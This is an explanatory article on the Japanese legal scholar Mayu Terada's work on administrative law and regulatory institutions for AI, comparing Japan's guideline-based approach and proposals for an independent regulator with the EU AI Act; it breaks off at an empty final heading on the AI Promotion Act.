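# Mayu Terada on administrative law and institutions for regulating AI in Japan

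## Terada's career and the legal background

Mayu Terada (寺田麻佑) is a Japanese legal scholar and a professor in the Graduate School of Social Data Science at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. Terada's faculty page, *MAYU TERADA*, lists advanced technology and law, administrative law, and information law as fields of study. Administrative law governs what public authorities may do to people and companies. For example, it determines which official may grant or refuse a licence, what procedure the official must follow, and what the applicant can do about a bad decision. Terada has applied it to technologies that change faster than statutes, first to telecommunications, later to drones and personal data, and since about 2017 to AI.

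In much of this work, Terada argues that Japan needs regulators with more independence from ministers. Terada also compares Japan's reliance on guidelines, which continues under the AI Promotion Act of 2025, with the binding duties of the EU AI Act of 2024. Some of Terada's more recent work, including a project on trust in generative AI, concerns government offices' own use of AI.

The allocation of nursery places shows what administrative lawyers ask about AI. Japanese cities decide which children get a place in a licensed nursery, and there are often more children than places. *「法律による行政の原理」から見た行政過程でのAI 活用* (Kurokawa, 2023), a study of AI under the principle that administration must rest on law, describes how Saitama City tried AI for this matching in 2017. An engineer would ask whether the system finds a good match and how fast, and an ethicist whether the criteria are fair, say to single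 parents. A system that is fast, accurate and fair could still fail on the questions an administrative lawyer asks: whether the city or the software made the decision, which statute or ordinance let the city make it that way, what reasons the city must give a family it refuses, and who can review the decision.

Terada sets out the general view behind such questions in *はじめに* (2020), the introduction to a book on public law and advanced technology. It begins with the standard position that public law sets a legal framework for the exercise of power and so protects freedoms that governments tend to infringe. Terada argues more specifically that the choice of how to regulate cannot be separated from the choice of which organisation regulates. If so, a government that chooses a guideline over a statute is also partly deciding who will write the rule, update it and notice when a company ignores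 it. In Terada's own assessment, no other research had analysed information and communications policy from this organisational angle. The book leaves AI undefined because Terada finds a definition too difficult, and it includes everything from narrow tools to general systems.

### The legal vocabulary

Hard law means binding statutes and regulations, usually backed by orders or penalties. A speed limit is hard law, and a driver who ignores it pays a fine and may lose their licence. Soft law covers guidelines, principles and official requests that no court enforces but that the authorities expect people to follow. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Japanese government asked people to wear masks on trains and in shops. Most did, though nobody risked a fine for refusing. Officials can write and change soft law quickly, which makes it attractive where technology moves fast. But a company can disregard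 it, often without penalty, and a company that thinks a guideline is wrong has little it can challenge in court.

Administrative guidance is of the same kind. It consists of non-binding requests or advice that Japanese agencies use to steer private conduct. For example, a city official might ask a developer to remove one storey from a planned block of flats because the neighbours would lose their sunlight. The developer may refuse, and Japanese cities generally have their own ordinances that forbid officials to punish the refusal. But many developers comply because they will need permits from the same city hall in the future. Terada's 2020 book examines guidance in the management of radio frequencies, which companies depend on the state for and cannot do business without.

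An administrative disposition is an agency's binding decision in an individual case, such as granting or refusing a permit. A letter telling a family that their child has no nursery place is also a disposition. The distinction between guidance and disposition matters because people can generally use the lawsuit Japanese law provides for overturning official decisions only against a disposition. The developer who gave in to an informal request may therefore be unable to bring such a suit.

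Under co-regulation, an industry body makes or applies the rules within a framework that the state sets and supervises. Germany's age labels for films work this way. The film industry's organisation examines each film, while the youth protection statute sets the age grades and gives the labels legal force. Terada considers German youth protection in the media a model worth studying for Japan, partly because direct ministerial control of broadcasting would be hard to reconcile with freedom of expression.

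A ministry is headed by a minister who sits in the cabinet, and its officials follow the minister's instructions. An administrative commission is a public body run by a panel of members who decide with some independence from ministers. The statutes that create commissions typically give members fixed terms and protect them from dismissal over an unwelcome decision. For example, the Personal Information Protection Commission can investigate a Japanese online shop that leaks its customers' addresses, while the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications regulates mobile phone companies. Voters can punish a government for what its ministers do, but they have less control over a commission that ministers cannot instruct.

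### Training, posts and public service

Terada earned a first law degree from Hitotsubashi in 2003, finished Keio University's law school in 2006 and completed Hitotsubashi's doctoral programme in law in March 2012. Terada's work in this period was partly on environmental law, including a Hitotsubashi research project on constitutional law and environmental protection from 2007 to 2010. Terada was also a visiting scholar at the University of Kassel in Germany in 2009–10. The host department specialised in both environmental and technology law, which makes Terada's later move to networks and AI look less abrupt.

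According to *TERADA Mayu 寺田 麻佑*, the record in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants, Terada was associate professor at International Christian University in Tokyo from 2012, senior associate professor there from 2019, and professor at Hitotsubashi University from 2022. The Hitotsubashi appointment began in September 2022 at a centre for social data science and moved to the new graduate school in March 2024. Hitotsubashi's staff profile, *寺田 麻佑*, is less complete and still lists an associate professorship at International Christian University as a current job.

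Terada continued to spend time in Germany, as a visiting fellow at Saarland University's Institute of Legal Informatics in the summers of 2018 and 2019 and from September 2022 to March 2023. The last stay overlapped with the first months of the Hitotsubashi professorship.

Terada has also held a visiting post at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project, which opened in April 2016 at RIKEN, Japan's large state-funded research institute. RIKEN's brochure, *革新知能統合研究センター*, describes the centre's work on basic AI techniques and on the ethical, legal and social problems that arise as AI spreads. Terada worked on the legal side. *EU情報通信法制と行政組織* (Terada, 2020), the final report on one of the research grants, lists talks at the centre's workshops in 2018 and 2019. One dealt with legal obstacles to the government's use of advanced technology, another with drones, and a third with the possibility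 of experimental legislation for AI.

Terada also has practical experience in government. According to Hitotsubashi University's profile, Terada became a member of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's review board on freedom of information and personal data in April 2013. Such boards give an opinion when someone appeals against an authority's refusal to release a document, so members gain direct experience of how official decisions are reviewed. The profile also lists membership of a committee that monitors tenders at the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office, from February 2013, and of the Ministry of Justice's council for the translation of Japanese laws, from May 2015. It gives no end dates, and its entry for Terada's university post is out of date, so some of these roles may have ended.

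Terada publishes in Japanese, English and German. The English work includes a 2019 article in the *Washington International Law Journal* on Japan's changing bureaucracy and governing structure. A 2024 article in German, written with Christian Geminn and Tomohiko Tatsumi, compares how Japanese and German public administration coped with the pandemic. Terada's most frequent co-author is the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura. They have written dozens of short papers together, many of them four to eight pages long and for study groups of the Information Processing Society of Japan. The papers cover new laws and drafts soon after they appear, from California's consumer privacy act to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

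KAKEN counts 312 research products under Terada's name, but this total includes duplicates because it lists an article once for each grant that supported it. One 2025 paper with Itakura appears four times. Of the 36 articles Terada reported for the 2017–19 grant, five were peer-reviewed. Much of this output is best read as quick, informed commentary on legislation as it develops, while the longer arguments are in the books and law journals.

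### From US telecommunications to AI

Terada has led four grants from Japan's main public research fund. Their titles and reports show how Terada moved from studying telephone and broadcasting regulators to writing about AI.

The first grant ran from August 2012 to March 2014, with 3.12 million yen, and dealt with telecommunications law in the United States, where a commission does much of the work that a ministry does in Japan. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' country survey, *アメリカ合衆国*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees both telecommunications and broadcasting under a 1934 statute. An agency inside the Department of Commerce advises the president and manages the federal government's own frequencies, and the Federal Trade Commission handles competition and consumer protection. According to the grant's summary, KAKEN's *米国情報通信法制の研究*, Japan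 introduced a commission system under strong American influence and later abolished it, and the Japanese debate about regulators is inseparable from that history.

The research consisted largely of reading and talking to people. Terada's 2012 annual report on the project lists three meetings at the University of California, Berkeley, attended by the Tokyo law professor Joji Shishido, a December seminar with Michael Marcus, formerly of the FCC, and a trip to the Library of Congress to research the background of the American statutes. According to KAKEN's summary, Terada concluded that making Japan's communications regulator more independent would require dealing with constitutional problems as well as with transparency. Terada knew about these constitutional problems, the main legal difficulty with independent regulators, before recommending one for AI.

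Terada began turning to Europe during the American project. The 2013 annual report mentions a lecture at Kassel that July on the US debate and its lessons for Japan. The next grant, for 2014–16, was for research on EU telecommunications law, particularly its independent agencies. The research covered BEREC, the body through which Europe's national telecommunications regulators coordinate. A book on EU and German communications law followed in 2017. Terada later acknowledged that the 2014–16 project had done little more than survey EU law and introduce the European debate about regulators, and that it had not covered AI or the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to networks).

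Those gaps were the reason for a third grant, in 2017–19, again on EU communications law and administrative organisation. Two events had made the subject more important. Britain voted in June 2016 to leave the EU, which put the reach of EU law in question, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) introduced rules that can bind companies outside Europe, including Japanese ones. Terada worked with Itakura and the information law scholar Satoshi Narihara, and brought Peter Leyland from London to speak on Brexit and Alexander Roßnagel from Kassel to speak on data protection.

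In the report's summary, Terada writes that Japan can build the EU's independent supervisory authorities and realistic approach to enforcement into its own data protection and communications law generally. In the body, Terada makes the weaker claim that comparison with the EU offers a lead towards solving Japan's problem with the independence of its supervisors. The weaker claim is safer to rely on, since the report is mainly an account of activities and does not work out how a European-style authority would fit the Japanese constitution.

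Terada began writing about AI during this third project, partly through work on aviation. Terada had written about the privatisation of air traffic control in 2015 and about Japan's new drone rules in 2016. By 2019 Terada was asking whether AI could take over the controllers' work. According to the introduction to the 2020 book, full replacement would be difficult at present. Terada (2019), *AI とガバナンス(規制)の枠組み*, an article on which fields suit regulation, also considers AI's limits. Its abstract argues that lawyers should for now design rules for a transitional period, in which AI gradually changes society, and should identify the areas where AI cannot easily replace people.

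Terada's fourth grant, for 2022–24, was the first with AI in its title. The Japanese subtitle, listed in KAKEN's *寺田 麻佑 TERADA Mayu*, refers to the progress of AI technology and the transformation of legal systems. The grant provided 15.21 million yen, nearly five times as much as the first, for joint research abroad. The plan recorded by KAKEN starts with the EU's hard law on AI, because it influences Japanese legislation and can serve as a reference for it. It also covers co-regulation, how the EU sets up flexible bodies to coordinate and regulate new technology, and what those bodies mean for Japan. Terada had asked a similar question about American law ten years earlier.

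## The case for an independent regulator

Terada's case for an independent regulator began with communications law. The 2017 book on EU and German law includes a description of Germany's Federal Network Agency, which enforces the law on electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. In Japan, three ministries divide that work. Tomohiko Tatsumi, an administrative lawyer and one of Terada's co-authors, cites the book on the agency's internal structure in *領域特定規制を担う行政組織について* (2022), a study of what Japan can learn from the agency.

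Terada came to AI through the regulation of large online platforms. *Administrative Organizations and the Development of Advanced Technology* (Terada 2019), an article in Hitotsubashi's law journal, examines how the EU and Japan regulate companies such as Google and Amazon, and then the problems of setting up new administrative bodies. According to the abstract, advances in AI and big data mean that an independent regulator "will be necessary".

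The 2020 book, 先端技術と規制の公法学 (*Public Law on Advanced Technology and Regulation*), followed six months later. The first three of the five chapters in its general part compare AI regulation in Japan, the United States and the EU, consider how AI may change the structure of government, and examine who should regulate communications and broadcasting. The last two discuss the mix of hard and soft law, where Terada prefers soft law for now. The other part of the book covers specific subjects, including radio spectrum, connected devices, online platforms, drones, air traffic control and smart cities. Some of the material predates the debate about AI. Tatsumi notes that the essay on regulatory methods and organisation in communications first appeared in 2016.

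Terada is more cautious in *はじめに*, the book's introduction, than in the article's abstract. Terada writes in the introduction that Japan needs to reorganise flexibly and set up bodies to supervise advanced technology, but leaves open whether it needs third-party bodies, and how and where it could create them. Terada asks only that people consider these questions seriously, and even puts the word "independent" in brackets when stating the book's purpose. The introduction is the better guide to what Terada is prepared to defend, because the stronger claim comes from a one-paragraph abstract.

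### The argument

Terada starts from the link between the method of regulation and the body that applies it. Regulators include industry associations as well as public agencies, and they may have to change when technology changes.

Regulating fast-moving technology takes expertise and coordination. If a drone delivers parcels and films the gardens it flies over, for example, the transport ministry is responsible for its flight, the communications ministry for its radio link, and the Personal Information Protection Commission for the footage. Each needs staff who understand drones, and somebody has to settle conflicts between their rules. Terada adds that because so many interests are involved, the process for reconciling them should be transparent.

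Broadcasting also demands political neutrality, because it is closely tied to freedom of expression and strongly influences democratic politics. Terada's 2017–19 grant report lists among its publications a note on a court case that shows the difficulty. In 2006 the communications minister ordered NHK, the public broadcaster, to pay particular attention to North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens in its international radio service. Even listeners who wanted more coverage of the abductions might not have wanted a minister to choose the subject. Opponents sued the state and NHK, arguing among other things that the orders violated their right to know, and the courts rejected their claims for damages.

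Terada then argues that ministries under the Cabinet may not have enough expertise or neutrality. An administrative commission is one possible remedy, alongside self-regulation and co-regulation, but Terada thinks it will work only if civil servants become more expert. In the chapter on the structure of government, Terada also calls for an independent body that can monitor how information circulates and how the administration makes decisions.

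Only one step in the argument, the need for neutrality, clearly requires a regulator that ministers cannot instruct. A ministry that lacks machine-learning engineers can hire some, and a cabinet office can coordinate ministries, perhaps better than a commission that has no authority over them. The argument is therefore strongest for broadcasting, for AI that selects the news people see, and for the government's own use of AI. It is weaker for an AI system that inspects welds in a factory, where the regulator mostly needs to understand welding and software.

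### Models from Europe and Japan

BEREC, which coordinates Europe's telecommunications regulators, issues guidelines on how to apply EU law. Terada discusses its part in the EU's policy on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat traffic equally. For example, a phone company that sells its own film service should not slow down a rival's. Any fine would come from the national regulator, which EU law already requires to be independent, rather than from BEREC. Japan could copy the practice of having specialists agree on and publish an interpretation of the law, but copying BEREC alone would not give it an independent regulator.

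Europe's data-protection authorities are closer to what Terada proposes. Under the GDPR they take no instructions from their governments, and they can investigate and fine companies. Terada sees a problem with the independence of Japan's own supervisors, and Japan also has a commercial reason to make them independent. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and having an independent supervisor is one of the factors it considers. Terada and Itakura wrote about this connection in 2018.

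The Japanese supervisor is the Personal Information Protection Commission, which began in 2014 as a narrower commission for data linked to the new national identity number and took its present form in 2016. Under the law on the 2001 reorganisation of the ministries, commissions should mainly implement policy. But Tatsumi points out that this commission has moved from mainly carrying out policy to helping make it, and now drafts the government's basic policy on personal information. This supports Terada's case for a regulator that shapes and coordinates policy as well as applying rules. In 1996, an advisory council to the old posts ministry argued that in a market changing as fast as telecommunications, the same organisation should write the rules and monitor compliance. The council meant this as a reason to keep both tasks in the ministry, but the data-protection commission's example suggests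 that Japan can also combine them outside a ministry.

Terada uses Germany's youth-protection bodies as a model for broadcasting and to show that an independent third party is possible in Japanese communications. In German television and online media, a commission of twelve experts, the KJM, certifies industry organisations that check content. If a broadcaster has submitted a violent film to such an organisation and followed its decision, the commission can normally step in only if the organisation went beyond the discretion the law allows it. The broadcaster gets a quick answer from people who know the business. The German bodies are less helpful as a model for AI in general, since a lender's credit model is much harder to inspect than a film and Japan has no long-established industry body for the task.

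### An auditor for the radio spectrum

Terada's most concrete proposal is to have a third party audit how Japan allocates radio frequencies. Terada and Itakura wrote a paper on the idea in 2017, and Terada presented it to public-utility economists in 2018 before taking it up in the book.

Suppose the communications ministry has one new band for mobile phones and three companies want it. The ministry publishes criteria, such as how much of the country each company will cover, compares the companies' plans and awards the band. Three years later, the winner has built half the masts it promised. The ministry must now decide whether it chose badly, and it has little reason to examine its own decision closely. An outside auditor could compare the number of masts built with the number promised and check whether the ministry judged all three plans the same way. It could also look for bands whose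 holders barely use them, and ask for records of any informal guidance the ministry gave during the process.

Television stations also need frequencies, which they get from a minister in the government they report on. An audit would make it harder for the minister to reward a friendly station or punish a hostile one without anyone noticing.

In the introduction, Terada says the aims are to use spectrum more effectively and allocate it more transparently, but does not set out the auditor's powers. An auditor that can only publish findings leaves the minister in charge, so the Diet, Japan's parliament, still knows whom to question, but the minister may ignore the auditor. If the auditor could cancel a spectrum award, it would be close to a full regulator and would need the same safeguards.

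Its influence would also depend on the courts. In a supplement to the chapter on communications, Terada examines the substantial-evidence rule, under which a court must accept a commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Suppose a commission finds that a company's recruitment software rejected women more often than equally qualified men. A court would have to accept that finding if the evidence could reasonably support it, even if the judges would have reached a different one. The judges would still interpret the law themselves. Japan's Radio Act applies the rule to findings by the council that hears objections to radio decisions, while competition law dropped it in a reform that took effect in 2015. The rule gives a commission's expertise legal weight, which Terada uses to support the case for commissions, but it also makes their mistakes harder to correct.

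### Accountability, capture and staffing

Japan's constitution gives executive power to the Cabinet and makes the Cabinet responsible to the Diet. If an independent commission bans a popular tutoring app and parents complain, the minister can truthfully tell the Diet that the government had no control over the decision. Defenders of commissions usually reply that the Diet creates them by statute, controls their budgets and approves their members. In the 2020 book Terada also insists that the Diet should debate basic policy on advanced technology, since the rules may shape the country's technical future and people's daily lives. This suggests that the Diet would set priorities and the commission would apply them. But Terada wants an expert regulator partly because technology moves too fast for detailed statutes, and a vaguer statute leaves the commission to make more of the policy itself.

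Germany has not fully resolved this conflict either. EU law bars the telecommunications regulator from taking instructions, while German constitutional law treats a minister's power to instruct officials as an important source of democratic legitimacy. According to Tatsumi, German lawyers disagree about how to interpret a provision that requires ministers to publish their instructions to the Federal Network Agency. The agency does have a direct link to parliament through a council of 16 members from each chamber, which proposes the agency's president and vice-presidents. Japan could borrow that arrangement without giving a minister control over individual cases.

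A regulator can also fall under the influence of the companies it regulates, which economists call capture. It deals with the same few firms for years, and they often know more than it does. Tatsumi describes two safeguards at Germany's Federal Network Agency. The agency covers several industries, so no single one dominates its attention, and panels make its important decisions, so a company would have to win over more than one official. A commission for AI alone would lack the first safeguard. It would probably also have to recruit from the companies it supervises, because many of the experts work there. Terada's demand for expertise therefore makes capture more likely unless the commission also has strict rules on outside jobs and on moving between the regulator and industry.

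Staffing may be the hardest practical problem. According to *Transforming Japan's Bureaucratic System*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, career officials in Japan stay in one organisation for 26.7 years on average, about twice as long as in the United States. But they change jobs within it every few years, and the system aims to produce generalists, so an official who has just learned how to test a language model may soon move to unrelated work, such as pensions. A commission that borrowed its staff from ministries would have the same problem, and those officials' next promotions would depend on the ministries they came from.

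How officials are promoted also affects their neutrality. In 2014 the government created a Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs and brought senior officials under unified management. *Japan's Problematic Administrative Reform*, a Nippon.com article, links serious flaws in policymaking under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to the changed relationship between political leaders and officials. Terada's 2019 article in English, *The Changing Nature of Bureaucracy and Governing Structure in Japan*, is on the same broad subject. Terada gave a talk with a similar title at a 2018 workshop in Taipei on the renewed dominance of the executive. If officials fear that displeasing the Cabinet will harm their careers, Terada's case for a separate body is stronger, but only if its staff can build a career there.

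### Which kind of independence?

Tatsumi separates four meanings of "independence" that discussions of regulators often run together:

- **Separation of ownership and regulation.** A state that owns shares in a company should not let that interest affect how it regulates the company. Public bodies held 34.86% of the telecommunications group NTT in August 2022, while a ministry regulated it.
- **Distance from the industry.** The regulator should be able to act against the companies it deals with every day.
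- **Freedom from political influence.** Ministers should not be able to dictate its decisions or dismiss its members for them. EU telecommunications law requires terms of at least three years and limits the grounds for dismissal.
- **Separation from the competition authority.** The regulator should be a different body from the one that enforces general competition law.

Terada's case for an independent regulator depends most on freedom from political influence, which the arguments about broadcasting and about monitoring government decisions both require. Independence from the industry is next in importance, especially for regulating the large platforms. Separating ownership from regulation matters for NTT, and a similar conflict arises when the government supervises AI systems that it has bought for its own offices. Terada's reasons do not show that the regulator must be separate from the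 competition authority. Japan's Fair Trade Commission is already independent, so the government could address some problems with platforms by extending the commission's powers instead of creating another body.

In the introduction, Terada writes of "independent" and "third-party" bodies without distinguishing between kinds of independence, which makes the proposal hard to turn into a statute. For example, fixed terms protect members from a minister but don't stop them from taking a job at a platform company afterwards. Tatsumi warns against reading too much into the European models. The EU wants independent regulators partly to stop member states from favouring their own companies in the single market, and Japan has no such market to maintain. But Tatsumi also cites earlier research that found that independent regulators are common abroad and Japan is the exception.

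### Shimpo's plan for an AI commission

Fumio Shimpo (2023), a professor at Keio University, proposes a much more specific body in *AI 規正論*. His "AI 規正委員会" would be a commission that supervises the use of AI by both companies and the government. It would be what Japanese lawyers call an Article 3 commission, after the provision in the law on government organisation. Such a commission can make decisions in its own name, while Article 8 councils sit inside ministries and mostly advise. According to Tatsumi, all of Japan's specialist bodies for utilities are Article 8 councils.

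Shimpo begins with a regulatory method, product certification, and works out which body it needs. The scheme is modelled on the EU's plans for high-risk AI. A company selling a covered system would have to show that it met technical standards and display a mark, much as makers of electrical goods in Japan do now. The commission would write the standards and have its own certification division. Shimpo wants the state to do the certifying because foreign authorities may not recognise private certificates. Japan's privacy mark for companies, which a private organisation runs, never achieved mutual recognition with the EU's data-protection seals.

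Shimpo's plan would give companies specific decisions to challenge. Shimpo would base the standards on the provisions of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act that cover applications and penalties, so a refusal to certify a system would presumably be an administrative disposition that the company could take to court. Terada's proposal is broader, covering areas such as broadcasting and how the state makes decisions, but Terada does not specify what the regulator would decide day to day.

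Shimpo is less careful about independence. The commission would also promote AI, for instance through special zones where companies can try out new systems, and this role may make it hesitate to refuse a certificate. Shimpo does not discuss how to choose the members or where to find the staff, while Terada at least makes better-trained officials a condition. Shimpo also concedes that international standards were already so far along that purely Japanese ones would struggle to compete. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 adopted neither approach and set up a strategy headquarters inside the Cabinet.

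## Guidelines or binding law: Japan compared with the EU

Terada considered which uses of AI need rules six years before the AI Promotion Act, in a 2019 article on AI's transitional period titled in English *A Framework of AI and Governance (Regulation)*. Its abstract separates two kinds of field. In some, AI cannot quickly replace the existing system but may change it later, and Terada wants a framework that suits this uncertainty. In others, people should stay responsible even in the future, and Terada wants regulation to protect those fields from AI. Hospital software that flags suspicious X-rays, for example, might need rules that officials can revise every year. If a society decides that only a human judge may send someone to prison, that rule has to hold even if using software becomes cheaper.

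The abstract does not assign guidelines or statutes to either kind of field, but in the 2020 book Terada prefers soft law for now. The two positions are compatible. Guidelines can apply while people are still learning what AI does, and statutes can cover the tasks they decide to keep for themselves, though it is difficult to know when to legislate.

### The EU's risk tiers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. *EU AI規則の概要* (2024), an overview by Japan's mission to the EU, describes four levels of risk and separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements before they go on the market. Chatbot providers must tell users they are dealing with AI, and the Act adds no new duties for most other software, such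 as spam filters.

Suppose a company in Osaka sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and has customers in Japan and Germany. In Germany, the EU's AI Act classes the software as high-risk because it is used for recruitment. The company has to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documents and logs, and let a person oversee and overrule the software. It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. It also needs a representative in the EU and must keep monitoring the software after the sale. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses, the limits are €35 million and 7%.

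Each member state appoints authorities that can inspect such systems and order companies to correct or withdraw them. The Act requires these authorities to work independently and impartially. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 for most high-risk rules, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission announced a plan to delay them by up to 16 months, to December 2027. According to *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026), a note from the Asahi Kasei group's research centre, the Commission was responding to large technology companies and the US government, which objected that strict rules would hold back innovation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve any change to the date, but the plan still weakens one argument for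 statutes, that they give companies a firm date to prepare for.

### Terada's questions about the draft

In October 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe (三部裕幸) spoke to a study group of Japan's communications ministry. Terada's one-page response, *三部裕幸先生のご発表へのコメント* (2022), consists of notes, many of them questions.

Terada asked who would sort AI systems into risk classes, since where the lines were drawn could greatly affect Japanese industry. If the European Commission left the decision to member states, the same rules might work differently in each. Terada also wondered whether a new commission would review AI or the data-protection commission might cover it too. It is unclear whether this meant European or Japanese authorities, because the question uses the Japanese commission's name in a passage about EU member states.

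Legislators listed the high-risk uses in the final Act, and companies decide whether their products fall under them. If the Osaka company sold a tool that only converts CVs to a common format, it could argue that the tool does a minor preparatory task and is not high-risk. It would have to document that view, and an authority could disagree. The ranking software does not qualify for this exception, which excludes systems that profile people. Terada's worry about national differences still applies, because authorities with very different staffs and budgets will interpret the same words.

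Terada also considered the Act's reach abroad a large risk, and asked whether a company could make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. It was unclear at the time how closely the EU would supervise foreign companies other than the largest technology firms. As adopted, the Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, and it can apply to a system elsewhere if people in the EU use its results. So the German employer can't avoid the rules by having its CVs ranked in Osaka. It is harder to predict whether a German authority would pursue a small company in Osaka.

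Terada wanted Japan to influence European rules before they were final. One route was the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, where Japan was an observer on the AI committee.

### Requests that work like laws

Terada's most debatable claim in the comments is that soft law in Japan has worked like hard law. Terada wrote that official requests and calls for self-restraint are extremely effective there, and that Japan should publicize this more. Terada attributed the difference to legal culture and warned that stricter regulation in Japan might go too far. If Japan did legislate, it would need to explain to the EU that it started from different assumptions, for example about how much facial recognition people accept.

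Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that companies comply with voluntary guidelines because they fear damage to their reputation, the loss of government support and stricter rules later. Leading companies also often sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which makes the guidelines awkward for them to ignore. Many technology firms were already following three earlier sets of guidelines when the government merged them into the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. But Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails.

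The success of requests during the pandemic is weak evidence that requests would work for AI. It was easy to see who wasn't wearing a mask in public, but people outside the Osaka company can't see whether it tested its rankings for bias. A request to be fair is also harder to follow than a request to wear a mask. Yoshinaga's reasons apply best to well-known companies that regularly deal with ministries, and less to little-known start-ups.

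Even where Terada is right, obeying guidance may leave people with less protection from the courts. If the Osaka company followed an official's advice to ignore gaps in employment, then, like the property developer who gives up a storey, it probably could not sue. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a company ask an agency to stop some kinds of guidance, but the agency itself considers the request.

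A rejected applicant is in a worse position, because a guideline gives her no claim against the employer or the company. Under the EU Act she could ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and could complain to an authority. Terada defends Japan's approach on the grounds that requests are effective. Their effectiveness is also a reason to add some of the safeguards of law, such as written reasons and outside review, though Terada does not draw that conclusion in the comments.

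### Sanbe's case for binding rules

The communications ministry had commissioned Sanbe to translate the EU's draft AI regulation, according to *Japanese translations of the Draft AI Regulation of the EU* (2022), a notice from Sanbe's law firm, Atsumi & Sakai. Sanbe also surveyed opinion abroad for the ministry. In the summary, *EUのAI規則案や米国におけるAIに関する法・倫理についての欧米における意見*, the European researchers, law firms and companies did not object to legislating on AI as such. They wanted a narrower definition of AI and disagreed about the effect on small businesses.

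Sanbe (2023), in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, a talk to a Japanese business federation, argued for using hard and soft law together. Existing statutes already apply to AI, so a country cannot really have soft law alone. Without new rules for self-driving cars, for example, a pedestrian hit by one might not know whether to sue the developer, the seller or the operator, and Sanbe thought that society would then reject the cars. Rules similar to those in the EU and the United States would make exports and investment easier. Sanbe also wanted the government to review existing law in priority areas, because each company would otherwise have to spend a great deal of time and money doing so.

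One of Sanbe's examples was a Japanese company that supplied facial recognition to a British police force. A court found the force's use of it unlawful. Sanbe argued that clear rules would have steered the company towards customers who could use the technology legally. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what the company would have sold instead.

Sanbe's argument from international agreement has weakened. Sanbe expected a federal US privacy bill to pass with bipartisan support, but it did not become law. European companies' apparent acceptance of the AI Act also looks less certain after the lobbying that preceded the Commission's plan for a delay. The points about existing statutes and unclear liability do not depend on what other countries do.

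### What companies and citizens want

For *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (2024), Ryo Ogawa, a law lecturer at Kokugakuin University, interviewed 13 Japanese companies about AI regulation in early 2023: nine members of an electronics industry association, the technology company NEC and three medical start-ups. Seven supported rules proportionate to risk. Six feared that strong legal rules could hold back innovation, while three thought rules might encourage companies to innovate. Four wanted an outside body to certify systems, which would protect their reputation and make internal approval easier.

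Seven companies also wanted guidelines that state explicitly what they must do. Ogawa takes this to mean that they wanted to be sure they had met their responsibilities if they followed the guidelines, an assurance the existing ones were not designed to provide. This is a problem for Terada's claim, because a guideline can hardly work like a law if companies cannot tell what it requires. The companies' practices also varied widely, from company-wide procedures to reliance on one employee's knowledge.

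To get citizens' views, Ogawa used almost the same case as the Osaka company's, an employer that uses AI to help screen job applications. Twelve people discussed it in four groups in November 2022. They worried most about AI replacing human judgement, and one 28-year-old man complained that people get no answer when they want to know how the AI reached a conclusion. They considered data-protection law a minimum, but did not want the state to control companies in detail.

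Ogawa approves of the risk-based approach and detailed checklists in the 2024 business guidelines, but criticises the guidelines for covering matters that need a statute. The study has some limits. NEC supported it and recruited the large companies, though its staff did not attend those interviews. The start-ups were all in medicine, where strict product rules already applied, so they may not represent small AI companies in general.

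### The Brussels effect and the later papers

Terada's question about two versions of a product is central to the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. She argues that companies extend EU rules to other markets when making separate products is impractical or too expensive. The Osaka company would probably keep one set of bias tests and logs for both markets, because they are part of how it builds the software. But it might also offer a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews. The EU bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission interprets this as including recruitment, so the company could switch the feature off in Germany and keep selling it in Japan.

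Japanese applicants might therefore get better-tested software without the rights that come with it in Germany. Only the Japanese government could give them a right to an explanation or an authority to complain to. Governments sometimes copy EU laws. In a 2025 paper, *欧州データ空間(European Data Space)戦略にみる EU データ主権強化の法的側面と課題からみる日本への示唆*, Terada and Itakura describe the GDPR as a global standard and a model for other countries' data-protection laws.

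KAKEN lists short papers in which Terada and Itakura followed the EU's AI rules. The first, in 2021, dealt with risk in the original proposal. In 2023 they turned to services built on language models, such as ChatGPT. These did not fit the proposal well because it classified systems by intended use, and the same model can be used for tasks as different as writing poems and ranking CVs. The EU later added separate duties for general-purpose models. In February 2025 Terada and Itakura presented a paper on the Brussels effect and its consequences for Japanese industry. Terada's twelve-page article in the *Hitotsubashi Business Review*, published in December 2024, compares the promotion of AI and digitalisation in Japan and the EU. KAKEN gives only titles, which show the topics Terada was working on but not the conclusions.

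On 3 March 2025 they presented a paper on the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A University of Tokyo seminar discussed the third draft on 19 March, according to *ブリュッセル効果への対応* (2025), a report on the series. The Commission published the final version that July. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and signing helps them show that they meet their duties under the Act. The EU therefore uses soft law too, but attaches it to binding duties and a regulator that can check compliance.

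### What the AI Promotion Act requires

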